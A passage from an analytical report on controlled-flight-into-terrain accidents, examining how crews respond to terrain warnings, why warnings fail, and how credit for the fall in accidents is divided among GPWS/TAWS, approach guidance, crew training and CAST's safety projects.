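| System gave no warning | 3 | 6% |
| No GPWS or TAWS, or not the latest EGPWS | 4 | 8% |

Investigators are much more likely to write about a terrain warning that a crew ignored than about one the crew obeyed, so an even split between failures and successes in their reports doesn't show that crews mishandle about half of all warnings. Suppose crews respond properly to 980 of 1,000 warnings in dangerous situations. If investigators describe all 20 failures but only 2 percent of the successes, the sample will contain about 20 of each. Crews would seem to fail half the time, although they fail only 2 percent of the time.

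IATA's sample is still useful for seeing what goes wrong. In one case, the crew ignored a warning they should have treated as genuine. In another, the pilot tried to respond but had trouble controlling the aircraft, perhaps because the wind and visibility had changed. Some airlines had no clear written procedure. IATA's 2016 study of nine CFIT accidents also found that some crews had enough time after a warning but delayed or made an inadequate maneuver.

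Bateman and NBAA disagree about how common such failures are. Bateman wrote that most pilots recover after EGPWS alerts. Meikle, of NBAA's working group, called response rates poor and said they seem to differ little between visual and instrument conditions or between day and night. If he is right, clear daylight can't explain most of the missing responses. But Bateman may count a pilot who levels off and lands safely without making the escape maneuver as having recovered, while Meikle may count the same pilot as not having responded.

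In March 2026 NBAA launched a short survey to find out why business pilots don't respond to warnings in time. Meikle said there were signs that crews think they have more time than they do, or don't believe the warnings. AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents* reports that NBAA sees pilot response and awareness, not missing equipment, as the core of the problem. The answers could improve training, but they can't show how often pilots respond to warnings, because pilots who answer may differ from those who don't, and pilots may not remember warnings they dismissed.

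### Crashes despite a warning system

Before dawn on 14 August 2013, UPS Flight 1354, an Airbus A300 cargo aircraft, was approaching Birmingham, Alabama. The crew planned to let the autopilot follow a calculated descent path, but they hadn't set up the flight management computer correctly. The captain switched the autopilot to a fixed rate of descent without briefing the first officer. EGPWS sounded "sink rate" when the aircraft was about 250 feet above the ground and descending at about 1,500 feet a minute.

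At that rate, the aircraft was ten seconds from the ground. The captain slowed the descent, but the aircraft hit trees about eight seconds after the alert. "Too low, terrain" sounded one second after the impact. Both pilots died. After this crash, Potter's claim of a perfect record for US-registered airplanes no longer held.

The aircraft did not have the latest EGPWS software, which would have given a slightly earlier warning. Honeywell had released important improvements to the software ten years before the crash. The older version began checking for low height near a runway between half a nautical mile and one mile from the threshold. The new version began at a quarter of a mile and required more height over the first mile. IATA listed the old software among the causes, along with the crew's inadequate response to the alert, their fatigue and their failure to monitor altitude.

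| Accident | Warning before impact | Why it did not save the flight |
|---|---|---|
| UPS 1354, Birmingham, 2013 | About 8 seconds | Late warning, and the crew only slowed the descent |
| Chartered passenger aircraft, 2011 | 4.1 seconds | Too late for the crew's go-around |
| New Sukhoi airliner, near Jakarta, 2012 | 38 seconds | Pilot suspected a database error and switched the system off |
| Airbus A321, Islamabad, 2010 | More than a minute | Crew took no action |
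| Tupolev Tu-154, Smolensk, 2010 | 18 seconds, the last 12 of them "pull up" | Crew ignored it and kept descending in fog |

The warning came too late in the 2011 crash, which killed 12 of the 15 people aboard. The crew began a go-around about two seconds after the first alert, as fast as the typical response in Honeywell's recordings, but hit the ground two seconds later. Better discipline in responding to warnings would not have saved this flight, though abandoning the badly flown approach earlier probably would have.

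**Inhibited warnings.** The 2011 aircraft had older equipment and was already set for landing, which disables some GPWS modes. TAWS also inhibits some warnings. Before the 2003 update, EGPWS ignored terrain less than 400 feet above the runway when the aircraft was near an airport. The update reduced this limit to 200 feet where the data were good enough. Both kinds of inhibition leave a gap in protection where many CFIT accidents happen.

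A terrain warning system can also be silent because someone has disabled it. In one of the three cases in IATA's sample where no warning sounded, investigators found that some of the airline's pilots, including the accident pilot, habitually pulled the EGPWS circuit breaker to stop nuisance warnings.

**Disregarded warnings.** The crews near Jakarta and at Islamabad and Smolensk had much more time than the crew of UPS 1354. Bateman judged that three of the four crashes he discussed (all but the one in 2011) would not have happened if the crews had responded as trained when the warnings began. He designed the system, so he had an interest in blaming the crews, but they had 18 seconds to more than a minute of warning, which supports his view. In the formula for effectiveness, these crashes reduce the share of correct responses, while late, inhibited and absent warnings reduce the share of timely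 warnings.

### Nuisance and false warnings

Some crews distrust terrain warnings because most of those they hear are not about real danger. Honeywell's recordings contain many nuisance warnings and many false ones, which come from a fault or wrong data. In 44 percent of terrain alerts, the destination runway was missing, usually because the airline had not updated the database, so a normal landing looked like a descent into open country. An error in the navigation system's position apparently caused another 13 percent. Real flight toward terrain or an obstacle, including premature descent, seems to have caused only about 2 percent.

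Honeywell collected and analyzed these data, and IATA did not check them. But even if 10 percent of alerts were real, a pilot who dismissed one would usually be right. Dismissing alerts is still dangerous because the few real ones sound the same as the others.

Among the earliest reports, Porter and Loomis found 29 of false or inappropriate alarms, and in 15 the complaint was distraction or loss of confidence. In 1976 a crew was landing with partly extended flaps because of a fault, and the GPWS was so loud that the pilots couldn't hear each other call out speed and height. On another flight, a false warning in gusty winds so distracted the crew that the aircraft lost a dangerous amount of speed near the runway. One pilot wrote that GPWS was more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one. The 1982 paper found no evidence that these alarms had caused any accident, though they could do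 so indirectly by leading a pilot to pull the circuit breaker and disable the system.

When manufacturers reduce unwanted warnings, they sometimes delay or remove useful ones too. Controllers often direct aircraft at about 1,000 feet above hilly ground, which could set off the mode that detects rising terrain, so the 2003 software turned this mode off above 950 feet. With that limit, the airliner that passed 1,082 feet above a mountain might have had no warning from this mode. That would have done no harm, but a crew still descending toward the mountain would have had less time to react, unless the newer look-ahead function warned them first.

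Some nuisance warnings have no technical remedy. NBAA's safety director, Mark Larsen, pointed to alerts on long visual approaches to Henderson, near Las Vegas. If the system often warns crews there when they can see they are safe, changing the approach may work better than telling pilots to take every alert seriously.

### Interference with satellite navigation

TAWS works best with a satellite position, which makes it vulnerable to interference. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. A wrong position or altitude can make the computer give a false warning or miss dangerous terrain. The older modes based on the radio altimeter should still work, so interference usually removes only part of the protection.

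Satellite faults caused only about 3 percent of terrain alerts in Honeywell's recordings, which end in mid-2012. Interference with satellite signals has since become enough of a concern that IATA, at a 2025 workshop on CFIT in Abuja, urged pilots and operators to report every case immediately to air traffic control and the authorities. This advice doesn't show how often interference causes false alerts or leads crews to switch the system off. Crews who expect false warnings on a route have an obvious reason to switch it off, and could forget to turn it back on before they descend.

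Accidents are too rare for interference to serve easily as a natural experiment, even though it disables the look-ahead function for reasons unrelated to the quality of the airline. At Honeywell's estimated accident rate for GPWS alone, 9 million flights without the look-ahead function would produce three accidents on average. That is nearly a quarter of the world's airline flights in 2025. A few years without such an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the function is unnecessary.

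A rise in accidents would also be hard to interpret. Interference can corrupt the crew's own navigation as well as the warning system, so some of the extra crashes would have happened even with a perfect TAWS. Crews who know about the interference may fly more carefully, which would hide some of the harm. If most of the interference happens at cruising altitude, far above any terrain, the affected flights would provide very little evidence about approaches.

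Premature descents would be more useful to study because they are far more common than accidents. Flight recorders store the aircraft's height whether or not TAWS is working. Airlines could use this data to compare how low crews descend before recovering on approaches to the same runways, with and without the look-ahead function.

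## Testing training, procedures and navigation as rival explanations

Records of individual warnings show that the warnings prevented some crashes, but they can't show how many other crews never needed a warning because better training, charts or runway equipment kept them clear of the ground.

Terrain warning and changes in training, procedures and navigation should each have affected the accident record differently. Terrain warning should reduce accidents only on aircraft that carry it, wherever they fly.

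| Change | When, and whom it reached | How it could prevent terrain accidents | Pattern it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAW | US radar facilities, by the late 1970s | Alerts a controller, who radios the crew | Fewer accidents under radar, with or without GPWS aboard |
| Confidential incident reporting | US pilots and controllers, from 1976 | Reveals confusing charts and clearances before they cause a crash | Slow improvement in many types of accident |
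| Crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information and challenge errors | Some airlines by 1985 | A second pilot catches the first one's mistake | Fewer crew-error accidents of all kinds, but only with two or more pilots |
| CFIT training aid | Offered to airlines worldwide, mid-1990s | Teaches how these accidents develop and how to escape | Fewer terrain accidents at airlines that used it |
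| Approach-and-landing campaign | Airlines worldwide, from 2001 | Teaches crews to fly steady approaches and abandon bad ones | Fewer approach and landing accidents, including overruns |
| Vertical guidance to runways | One runway at a time, over decades | Shows crews continuously whether they are too low | Largest fall close to the runway |
| Satellite navigation and moving maps | Mostly newer aircraft at first | Shows crews where they are | Fewer accidents that begin with a navigation error |
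| Newer aircraft | Gradually, as airlines replaced old ones | Combines several of these improvements | Fewer accidents of many kinds in newer aircraft |

### The sharp fall after 1974

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Education and Training Aid*, which an international task force wrote in the mid-1990s, the FAA still held in early 1974 that existing instruments and procedures gave "safe and adequate terrain clearance" as long as crews were disciplined. CFIT accidents had reached a record high in 1973, so the procedures, at least as crews actually followed them, were not enough by themselves.

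CFIT accidents to large US jets began to fall in 1975. The training aid calls GPWS "a major reason" but also credits wider radar coverage, MSAW, better runway lighting and more runways with radio guidance. It says there were eight accidents a year before the fall, but gives the later rate as one every two years in one passage and one every five years in another, so the fall could be 16-fold or 40-fold. Porter and Loomis's counts give only an 8.5-fold fall. Eight may have been the number in the worst year rather than the average.

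Confidential reporting and CRM came too late to start this decline, though both may have helped to keep the number of accidents low afterward. The confidential reports that Porter and Loomis searched began in 1976, and in 1985 the Civil Aviation Authority still described CRM as something that "a number of airlines" had introduced. The remaining candidates are GPWS, MSAW, better radar, the changes to charts and controllers' wording that followed TWA 514, and a return to normal luck after some very bad years.

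MSAW is the most serious rival explanation because it does much the same job as GPWS. A computer on the ground projects each aircraft's path and alerts the controller if the path meets terrain or an obstacle. The controller has to notice the alert and radio the crew, who then have to act. MSAW accounted for three of Porter and Loomis's six probable saves, as many as GPWS.

If radar and minimum safe altitude warnings caused most of the fall in controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), US aircraft without a ground proximity warning system (GPWS) should have benefited too. Regional airlines flew mostly turboprops, and the FAA did not adopt a rule requiring GPWS on those until 1992, with compliance due by April 1994. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's training aid, regional airlines without GPWS lost an average of three aircraft a year to CFIT while large airlines were losing one every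 two years.

This suggests that GPWS did more than MSAW, but the training aid doesn't report how many aircraft the regional airlines lost before 1975 or how many flights they made. These airlines probably also used more small airports without radar, where MSAW could not have helped them. MSAW could still account for a substantial part of the decline.

### Approaches with and without vertical guidance

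An instrument landing system (ILS) combines the glideslope with a second radio beam that marks the runway's direction. Pilots call an approach with both kinds of guidance a precision approach. In a nonprecision approach, they have guidance only on direction and must control their height using the altimeter and the chart.

The best evidence on the difference comes from Khatwa, Roelen and colleagues (1996), in *An evaluation of approach and landing factors influencing airport safety*. They collected 132 accidents of all types, not just CFIT, from 1984 to 1993 in which an aircraft was lost during approach or landing at one of 557 major airports. They also estimated how many landings took place on each runway and what equipment it had, so they could compare accidents with ordinary flights.

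They concluded that nonprecision approaches had about five times the risk of precision approaches, a figure that other researchers have repeated. But their formula compares nonprecision approaches with the *average* approach. Of the 62 accidents on precision or nonprecision approaches, 27 (44 percent) happened on nonprecision ones, which made up 8.3 percent of landings. Dividing the share of accidents by the share of landings gives their 5.2. Dividing each group's accidents by its own landings compares the two kinds of approach directly and gives a ratio of 8.5, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14.

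The same correction changes their other results.

| Condition | Published ratio (95 percent interval) | Accident rate compared with flights without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprecision approach | 5.2 (3.9–6.9) | 8.5 times |
| No broadcast of current weather | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 4.7 times |
| No approach radar | 3.1 (2.4–4.0) | 4.1 times |
| No approach lights | 1.4 (1.0–2.0) | 1.6 times |
| High terrain near the airport | 1.2 (0.9–1.6) | 1.3 times |
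| No lights showing the descent angle | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) | 0.7 times |

The weather broadcasts in the second row are useful, partly because they include the pressure setting for the altimeter, but it is hard to believe that they cut the accident rate almost fivefold. Airports that have them are usually large and well equipped in other ways, and the airlines that fly there may be better too. These differences must also account for part of the 8.5 in the first row.

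In Africa and Latin America, where many runways had an ILS but no radar, Khatwa and colleagues found no clear difference in risk between airports with and without radar. Radar appeared to reduce risk in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, where it usually accompanied an ILS, so the ILS may account for much of radar's apparent benefit. This also weakens the case for MSAW, which depends on radar, although airports with radar did not necessarily have the alerting software.

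The result for nonprecision approaches is more robust. It appeared in all five regions with enough accidents to test, with published risk ratios from 3.0 in Latin America to 7.7 in the Asia-Pacific region, so differences between rich and poor regions can't explain all of it. The type of approach was unknown in 57 of the 132 accidents. Even if all 57 were precision approaches, the risk on nonprecision approaches would still be 3.2 times that on precision approaches, and it would be 26 times as high if all 57 were nonprecision.

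The ratio is probably too high because the researchers classified accidents by the approach the crew flew, but landings by the best approach the runway offered. If a crew crashed while flying a nonprecision approach to a runway with an ILS, the accident counted as nonprecision and the landing as precision.

### How much could vertical guidance explain?

If the guidance accounted for the whole 8.5-fold difference, giving every runway in the study an ILS would have reduced these accidents by 38 percent, or 1.6-fold, because only 8.3 percent of landings lacked it. In Latin America, where nearly a quarter of landings lacked it, the same calculation gives a reduction of roughly 60 percent.

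The effect could have been larger in earlier decades. If half of all landings had once been nonprecision, reducing that share to 8.3 percent would have cut the accident rate by almost two-thirds. Because airports had to buy and install precision-landing equipment one runway at a time, the change could account for a good part of a slow decline over several decades, but not for most of a sharp fall in two or three years.

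Vertical guidance should also have changed where aircraft crashed. The Flight Safety Foundation's training aid compares 75 CFIT accidents and incidents from 1972–1977 with 40 from 1986–1990. Of the earlier events, 25 happened more than eight nautical miles from the runway, and most of the rest inside the middle marker, a radio beacon roughly half a mile from the runway. The later events were spread fairly evenly along the approach. The training aid suggests that new ILS equipment and approach lights may be the reason.

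GPWS alone should have produced the opposite change, because it is least effective against a steady descent just short of the runway. The shift is therefore some of the best evidence that approach guidance prevented accidents GPWS would have missed.

The training aid is weak evidence because it mixes accidents with incidents and doesn't give the number of flights. It also labels the events on its graph as undershoots, a category that some later statistics keep separate from controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). The Flight Safety Digest study of CFIT accidents found that crashes during the approach still became more frequent closer to the runway. Its sample included many small operators, whose airports were less likely to have an instrument landing system (ILS).

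Other accident counts are consistent with the risk study. The Civil Aviation Authority reviewed nine crashes on flat ground or water, and only one happened on a full ILS approach. In the Flight Safety Digest sample, almost 60 percent of the 66 approach accidents whose approach type was known happened on nonprecision approaches. Such approaches made up only 8.3 percent of landings at major airports, though their share must have been higher at the smaller airports in the sample.

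Accidents on nonprecision approaches also continued after the first generation of terrain warning was introduced. Flight International reported in 2000 that large jets had 20 such accidents in ten years, with 917 deaths, while turboprops had only two. It concluded that jets were at far higher risk on these approaches, but we can't infer that without knowing how many such approaches each type of aircraft flew.

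A better procedure can provide some of the benefit of an ILS. On many nonprecision approaches, crews descended in steps, leveling off at each minimum altitude, so a crew who lost track of their position could start the next descent too early. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Airport Safety* (1996), the full version of the study of 132 accidents, explains how to replace the steps with one constant descent. The crew check their altitude against the chart, which gives the correct altitude at several distances from the runway. Satellite navigation later allowed vertical guidance at runways without an ILS. Both changes should reduce accidents near the runway even for aircraft with no terrain warning.

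### Crew resource management

Crew resource management (CRM) was a response to accidents in which someone in the cockpit had the information to prevent the crash but did not speak up or was ignored. Two of the nine crashes on flat ground or water involved mistakes that the Civil Aviation Authority thought a well-coordinated crew should have caught. In one, an altimeter was set wrongly, and in the other, someone accidentally deployed the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift.

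The Civil Aviation Authority expected CRM to help but had no results to report. The Flight Safety Digest study allows a rough estimate of its potential. Excluding 48 accidents to single-pilot aircraft leaves 108 in which CRM might have mattered. In at least 31 of these, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. If CRM had corrected all of these failures and each correction had saved the aircraft, there would have been 29 percent fewer accidents in this group, a reduction by a factor of 1.4. The potential may have been larger, because the accident summaries often left out what the crew did.

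CRM is meant to prevent crew errors of all kinds, so it should have reduced other accidents as well. Burin wrote in early 2009 that the industry was not making much progress against loss of control, which had overtaken CFIT as the leading cause of death in commercial jet accidents. Commercial jets had four loss-of-control accidents in 2007 and six in 2008. In many loss-of-control accidents, the aircraft responds normally until the crew put it in a position they can't recover from, so better teamwork should prevent some of them.

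This is evidence against general crew training as the main reason for a large fall specific to CFIT. CRM may still have helped, since loss of control might have become more common without it. Researchers could watch crews in a simulator to see whether training makes them challenge errors more often. To estimate how many accidents training prevented, they would also need to know how often a challenge stops a crash, but CFIT accidents are too rare to measure that directly.

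### The training aid and the tool kits

The CFIT training aid was aimed directly at terrain accidents. It called for airlines to limit how fast crews could descend near the ground, and for crews to question controllers' instructions that might lead into terrain and to abandon any approach that was not steady by 500 feet. It also provided a classroom course, which the task force expected to take at least half an hour, and simulator exercises, which it expected to take up to five minutes in each of two sessions.

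The Flight Safety Foundation wrote in the training aid that CFIT rates had fallen greatly in some areas where airlines already gave such training and worked closely with organizations on the ground, but it gave no figures. Those areas may also have had more GPWS, radar and ILS equipment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the equipment.

Accident investigations don't settle whether training explains the decline either. In the Flight Safety Digest sample, information on the crew's training was missing for 81 percent of the accidents. Reports described it as inadequate in 23 cases and adequate in 7. Investigators are more likely to mention training when they find fault with it, and the study had no data on the training of crews who didn't crash.

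The training aid also warned that CFIT could destroy one airliner a week by 2010 if the accident rate stayed the same. But its chart shows 28 CFIT accidents to commercial jets in 1989–1995, or four a year. At a constant rate, 52 accidents a year would require 13 times as many flights. Anyone who used this forecast to estimate *r*\* would credit the training with preventing dozens of accidents a year that were never likely to happen.

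The later campaign against approach and landing accidents began more carefully, with a task force study of 287 fatal accidents from 1980 to 1996. According to Learmount, a journalist who reported on the findings, the most common primary cause was a crew member omitting an action or taking the wrong one. Learmount also reported the task force's forecast that fatal approach and landing accidents would rise from 15 to 23 a year by 2010 if the trend continued. Fewer accidents than forecast in 2010 would not prove that the campaign worked, because airlines were installing TAWS in the same years.

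By early 2009 the Flight Safety Foundation had distributed more than 40,000 tool kits and held 30 workshops around the world. These numbers don't measure how many pilots used the material, or whether those who did flew better approaches. Burin, who worked for the Foundation, wrote only that "it is hoped" that the campaign had contributed to recent success.

Burin's accident counts changed in the expected direction. Approach and landing accidents made up 12 of the 17 major accidents to commercial jets in 2007 and 8 of 19 in 2008. If their underlying share had not changed, there would be about a one in twelve chance of a drop at least that large. There were two CFIT accidents in each year.

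The Foundation could have tested the campaign by holding the workshops in some regions first and comparing recorded flight data. Unsteady approaches happen often enough that a few months of flights might have shown whether crews changed their behavior.

### Newer aircraft and better maps

Moving maps are a plausible rival explanation to TAWS because they can prevent the navigation error that leads to the warning. The Civil Aviation Authority proposed in 1985 that electronic displays should show an aircraft's track in relation to high ground. But new navigation equipment also creates new kinds of mistakes, such as the wrong entry at Cali.

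Fleet renewal is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because GPWS had been standard on most new airliners since 1974. An airline that replaced an old jet without GPWS usually got terrain warning, better displays and more reliable engines together. Crediting the resulting improvement to newer aircraft therefore gives them some of the credit that belongs to GPWS.

Airlines were also slow to retire jets without GPWS. The Flight Safety Foundation's training aid estimated that they would retire half of them over the next 15 years. Jets without GPWS made up less than 5 percent of the world fleet but had nearly half of the CFIT accidents. Per aircraft, they crashed into terrain about 19 times as often as the rest of the fleet.

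Some of that difference was due to their age, their airlines and the airports they used. Old jets retrofitted with GPWS or TAWS would be a good test. The airframe, airline and routes would stay the same, so a fall in their CFIT rate could not be due to newer aircraft. If training improved at the same time, other crew-error accidents on those jets should have fallen too.

### The decline since the mid-1990s

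Dates are much less helpful in separating the rival explanations for the second period of improvement than for the 1970s. The training aid and the first EGPWS both appeared in the mid-1990s. The tool kits followed from 2001, while airlines were working toward the TAWS deadlines of 2005 and 2007. Any of these could have contributed to a fall in CFIT in the 2000s. The 3.6-fold fall in IATA's figures between 2008–2012 and 2013–2017 came after both deadlines, so late installation, training, satellite approaches and newer aircraft could all have contributed.

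None of the ten jets in Burin's count of CFIT accidents had a working TAWS, although most of the fleet carried the system. A general improvement in training should have helped aircraft both with and without TAWS. To explain this pattern, better training would have had to reach the airlines with TAWS and miss almost all of those without it.

An airline that puts off buying safety equipment may also ignore free training material. If TAWS had no effect, other factors would have to make a roughly 30-fold difference in danger. Poor training might account for part of that difference, but the existing evidence on training does not show an effect anywhere near that large.

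TAWS is therefore the best explanation for the sharp difference between equipped and unequipped jets. Approach guidance, CRM and fleet renewal fit a slower decline across many kinds of accident. The training campaigns were quick enough to cause a sharp change, but nobody has measured their effect well.

### Teaching crews to respond

Some training can't be a rival explanation to the warning system, because it helps only when the warning sounds. Crews who know the escape maneuver have no reason to use it unless they hear an alert, and the alert does little for crews who don't believe it or don't know how hard to climb.

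The first GPWS sets show how warning equipment and crew response depend on each other. The Flight Safety Foundation's training aid reports that these sets gave a "pull up" warning about once every 750 flights, and that 83 percent of pilots in an early survey were worried about false or nuisance alerts. By the mid-1990s the rate had fallen to about one in 5,000 flights for short-haul airlines and one in 7,000 for long-haul ones. Fewer unnecessary warnings should make crews more willing to obey them, but the task force thought the industry was still trying to regain pilots' confidence 20 years later.

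In the Flight Safety Digest sample, the crew's reaction was known for 12 accidents to aircraft with GPWS. Eight crews did not begin an escape maneuver, and none of the other four is known to have flown it correctly. These crashes show what training needed to correct, but not how often crews normally respond to warnings.

Training of this kind raises the share of correct responses in the earlier formula for effectiveness. In the example given with it, crews responded correctly to 80 percent of timely warnings, and the device prevented about 72 of every 100 accidents. If crews responded correctly to only 60 percent, it would prevent about 54. Training that raised the share from 60 to 80 percent would therefore cut crashes from 46 to 28. The same training would prevent none of the 100 accidents on aircraft without the device.

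Researchers can separate the effects of two parts of a CFIT course by comparing aircraft with and without GPWS or TAWS. Lessons on charts, altimeters and safe altitudes should reduce terrain accidents on all aircraft, while practice in the escape maneuver should reduce them only on aircraft with a warning system. An airline that flies both kinds of aircraft could compare how often its crews descend too low, and how they recover, before and after each part of the course.

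## Dividing credit among measures that work together

*Safer Skies*, a 2003 magazine article from the US pilots' union ALPA, lists possible reasons for the improved accident rate. They include crew resource management, new training programs, the sharing of flight data, and joint projects by government, unions and industry to prevent CFIT and other kinds of accident. Many of these changes had come within the previous five years.

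Even if researchers knew exactly what each measure does by itself, they would still have to decide how to divide the credit. If a terrain warning and a better procedure would each have prevented the same crash, giving both full credit counts that crash twice. CAST faced this problem on a large scale because it was adopting dozens of measures at once and wanted to know how much safer they made flying.

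### How CAST scored safety measures

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, described the method in an article for AeroSafety World (2007). It went roughly like this:

1. CAST listed the fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of US airlines from 1987 through 1996, including scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. It assigned each accident to a single type.
2. The CFIT team took 10 well-documented accident reports, worked out the sequence of events in each, and listed what had gone wrong.
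3. For each problem, the team proposed measures that might have helped. It ended up with 106 and scored each for effectiveness.
4. A second team judged which measures were feasible and turned the best ones into eight projects.
5. A third team weighted every accident in CAST's data by its severity and estimated how much each project would reduce the risk of each accident.
6. The third team then tracked how far airlines, manufacturers and government had carried out each project.

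With only ten case studies, a single accident can change a measure's apparent effectiveness by ten percentage points. The reports also came from several countries. Bozin, in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, credits the low number of US terrain accidents jointly to full radar coverage, MSAW and mandatory GPWS, and argues that Americans should therefore learn from accidents in places without all these layers. Studying those accidents is a good way to find hazards, but it can make a measure look more effective than it would be in the United States, where a controller with MSAW might already catch the error the measure is meant to correct.

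Unlike a count of deaths, the severity weights don't make a crash count more because more people were aboard. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* gives 65 accidents a combined weight of 13.9 full planeloads. In the usual version of this unit, a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1.

Matthews describes these steps without giving the formula that combines them. The simplest one that fits his description is:

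share of risk removed = sum of (severity × effectiveness × implementation) / sum of severities

Suppose three accidents have severities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A project would remove 80 percent of the risk of the first, none of the second and half of the third. Weighted by severity, these reductions add up to 0.85 out of 1.6, or 53 percent. If only 90 percent of flights have the new equipment, the figure falls to 48 percent.

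This is enough for one project. But if a second project would remove 50 percent of the risk of the first accident, adding that to the first project's 80 percent gives 130 percent, which is impossible. The model needs a rule for overlap, and the choice of rule affects how much credit each project gets.

### Where TAWS ranked

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) gives a formula for prioritizing projects, not for dividing credit among them. The team multiplied each measure's effectiveness, scored up to 6, by its feasibility, scored from 1 to 3. A project was high priority if at least one of its measures scored 5.1 or more. Thirteen of the 20 projects, including TAWS, were high priority.

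We can't use this formula to divide credit afterward, because it includes feasibility, which no longer matters once airlines have adopted the measures. A measure with an effectiveness of 6 and a feasibility of 1 gets the same score as one with an effectiveness of 2 and a feasibility of 3, even though the first is three times as effective by CAST's own ratings.

A low rank doesn't show that a measure was worthless. MSAW fell below the cutoff in this ranking, which concerned approach and landing accidents, but the CFIT team had already started an MSAW project. Crew resource management also fell below the cutoff as a separate project, but CAST included it in a high-priority project on flight crew training.

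The CFIT Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) assigns the device no share of the risk reduction. The plan's goal for the device was to eliminate CFIT accidents among US operators, and its indicator of success was an airline CFIT rate of zero. By then, US airlines had so few of these accidents that a year without one was more likely than not, even with the older equipment. The team still had to develop a way to measure effectiveness.

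The plan also shows that TAWS could deserve most of the credit for a fall in CFIT while CAST deserves little of the credit for TAWS. The FAA proposed the TAWS rule in August 1998, about three months before CAST received the CFIT team's analysis. By the time of the plan, members of the main US airline association were voluntarily fitting TAWS to about 4,300 aircraft, more than 90 percent of the US airline fleet, and expected to be largely finished in 2003.

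### The 73 percent and the 83 percent

CAST's best-known results are two percentages that are easy to confuse. The first comes from the model. According to Matthews, CAST's measurement team estimated that its projects had removed 73 percent of the risk by the end of fiscal year 2007. But early in the same article, he writes that the risk of fatal accidents "declined 73 percent in the United States", as if someone had observed this in the accident record.

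The fall in risk by 2007 is an estimate. The accompanying chart combines the level of implementation in 2007 with accidents from 1987 to 2000. To observe the fall, CAST would have needed accident data from after 2000, and this data set has none.

Matthews then compares the 73 percent with the 80 percent target that a White House commission set in 1997. But the 73 percent comes from a model, while the target was for the rate of actual fatal accidents. The estimated reduction also depends on the unit used. CAST estimated that accidents cost US airlines an average of $90 per flight and that its plan would lower this to $32, a cut of 64 percent.

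The other percentage describes a decline that had reportedly already happened. In *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the FAA puts the fall in US commercial fatality risk at 83 percent from 1998 to 2008 and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), had published the same figure with the same list of causes. Anyone who quotes the 83 percent as CAST's achievement leaves out the other causes.

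The FAA doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. It presumably averaged over several years, in which case the result depends on which years it used. Simply comparing deaths in the two years couldn't have produced the figure, because US airline accidents killed one person in 1998 and three in 2008, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

| Starting years | Deaths | Deaths in 2006–2008 | Fall |
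|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 84 | 54 | 36 percent |
| 1994–1996 | 787 | 54 | 93 percent |

These figures count total deaths rather than deaths per flight, so they somewhat understate the improvement. But the difference between the rows comes almost entirely from a run of crashes in the mid-1990s. That run was the reason for creating CAST, so some of the later improvement was probably a return to more normal luck.

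If we take both percentages at face value, they are consistent. CAST's projects left 27 percent of the risk, and 17 percent remained in the end, so new aircraft and everything else would have had to remove 37 percent of that remainder. This is plausible, but it is equally plausible that CAST's experts rated their projects too high and that new aircraft removed more of the risk.

Even if the model matched reality perfectly, we would not know whether the experts had scored each measure correctly. Suppose there are only two measures, a device and a training course, and each removes a fixed share of whatever risk the other leaves. If the device removes 70 percent and the course removes 10 percent, the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. The same risk remains if the device removes 10 percent and the course 70, or if the device removes 46 percent and the course 50. All three pairs give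 a 73 percent reduction, so we can't distinguish between them using a record of total accidents.

The scores therefore need separate evidence, and CAST based them on expert judgment. Researchers writing in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* similarly thought that a joint safety team's findings on CFIT might have benefited from a more detailed analysis of human error in a larger number of accidents. Their own analysis of 1,407 CFIT accidents in general aviation supported many of the team's recommended measures. That makes the choice of measures more credible, but it doesn't show how many accidents each one prevents.

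### What the auditors said in 2000

The US General Accounting Office (2000), Congress's auditor, anticipated this problem in *Safer Skies Initiative Has Taken Initial Steps to Reduce Accident Rates by 2007*, a review of the wider FAA program that included CAST's work. Five of the program's teams had begun putting measures into effect, but only one had an adequate way to find out whether its measures worked.

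That team was dealing with engines that break apart and throw out fragments. Its job was easier than the CFIT team's because it relied on one main measure, more thorough inspections, and could track two things that inspections should affect. These were the number of cracks found in engine disks and the rate of serious engine failures, which the team wanted to halve from 0.9 to 0.45 per 10 million departures.

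The CFIT team had already started several measures and was considering dozens more. The General Accounting Office warned that even with suitable data, it might be hard to tell whether one measure, a group of measures or something outside the program had caused a change. US commercial aviation had only 85 fatal accidents of all types from 1988 through 1997, too few to identify the cause.

The auditors recommended counting precursors, events that often come before an accident but usually end safely. For CFIT, the team was considering counting alerts from the enhanced warning equipment. The manufacturer had reported 14 recoveries from impending crashes between March 1996 and December 1999, by which time more than 4,000 aircraft had the equipment.

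Alerts are common enough to count, but they would be a misleading measure of what TAWS achieves. Better charts and training should reduce the number of alerts per flight, because fewer crews get close to terrain. TAWS reduces alerts only when crews use its display to stay farther away. A fall in alerts would therefore be evidence mostly for the other measures. To judge TAWS, researchers would need to know how often crews recover from a dangerous approach to terrain with and without the device.

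The General Accounting Office also found weaknesses in how implementation was tracked, and CAST's later estimate depended on that tracking. The commercial aviation committee's reports lacked important milestones, though the committee agreed to improve them. Elsewhere in the program, the Department of Transportation had reported that all the cabin safety work was complete when some of it was not. Checking whether thousands of pilots have learned to respond to TAWS is much harder than counting the aircraft that carry it.

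### When measures overlap

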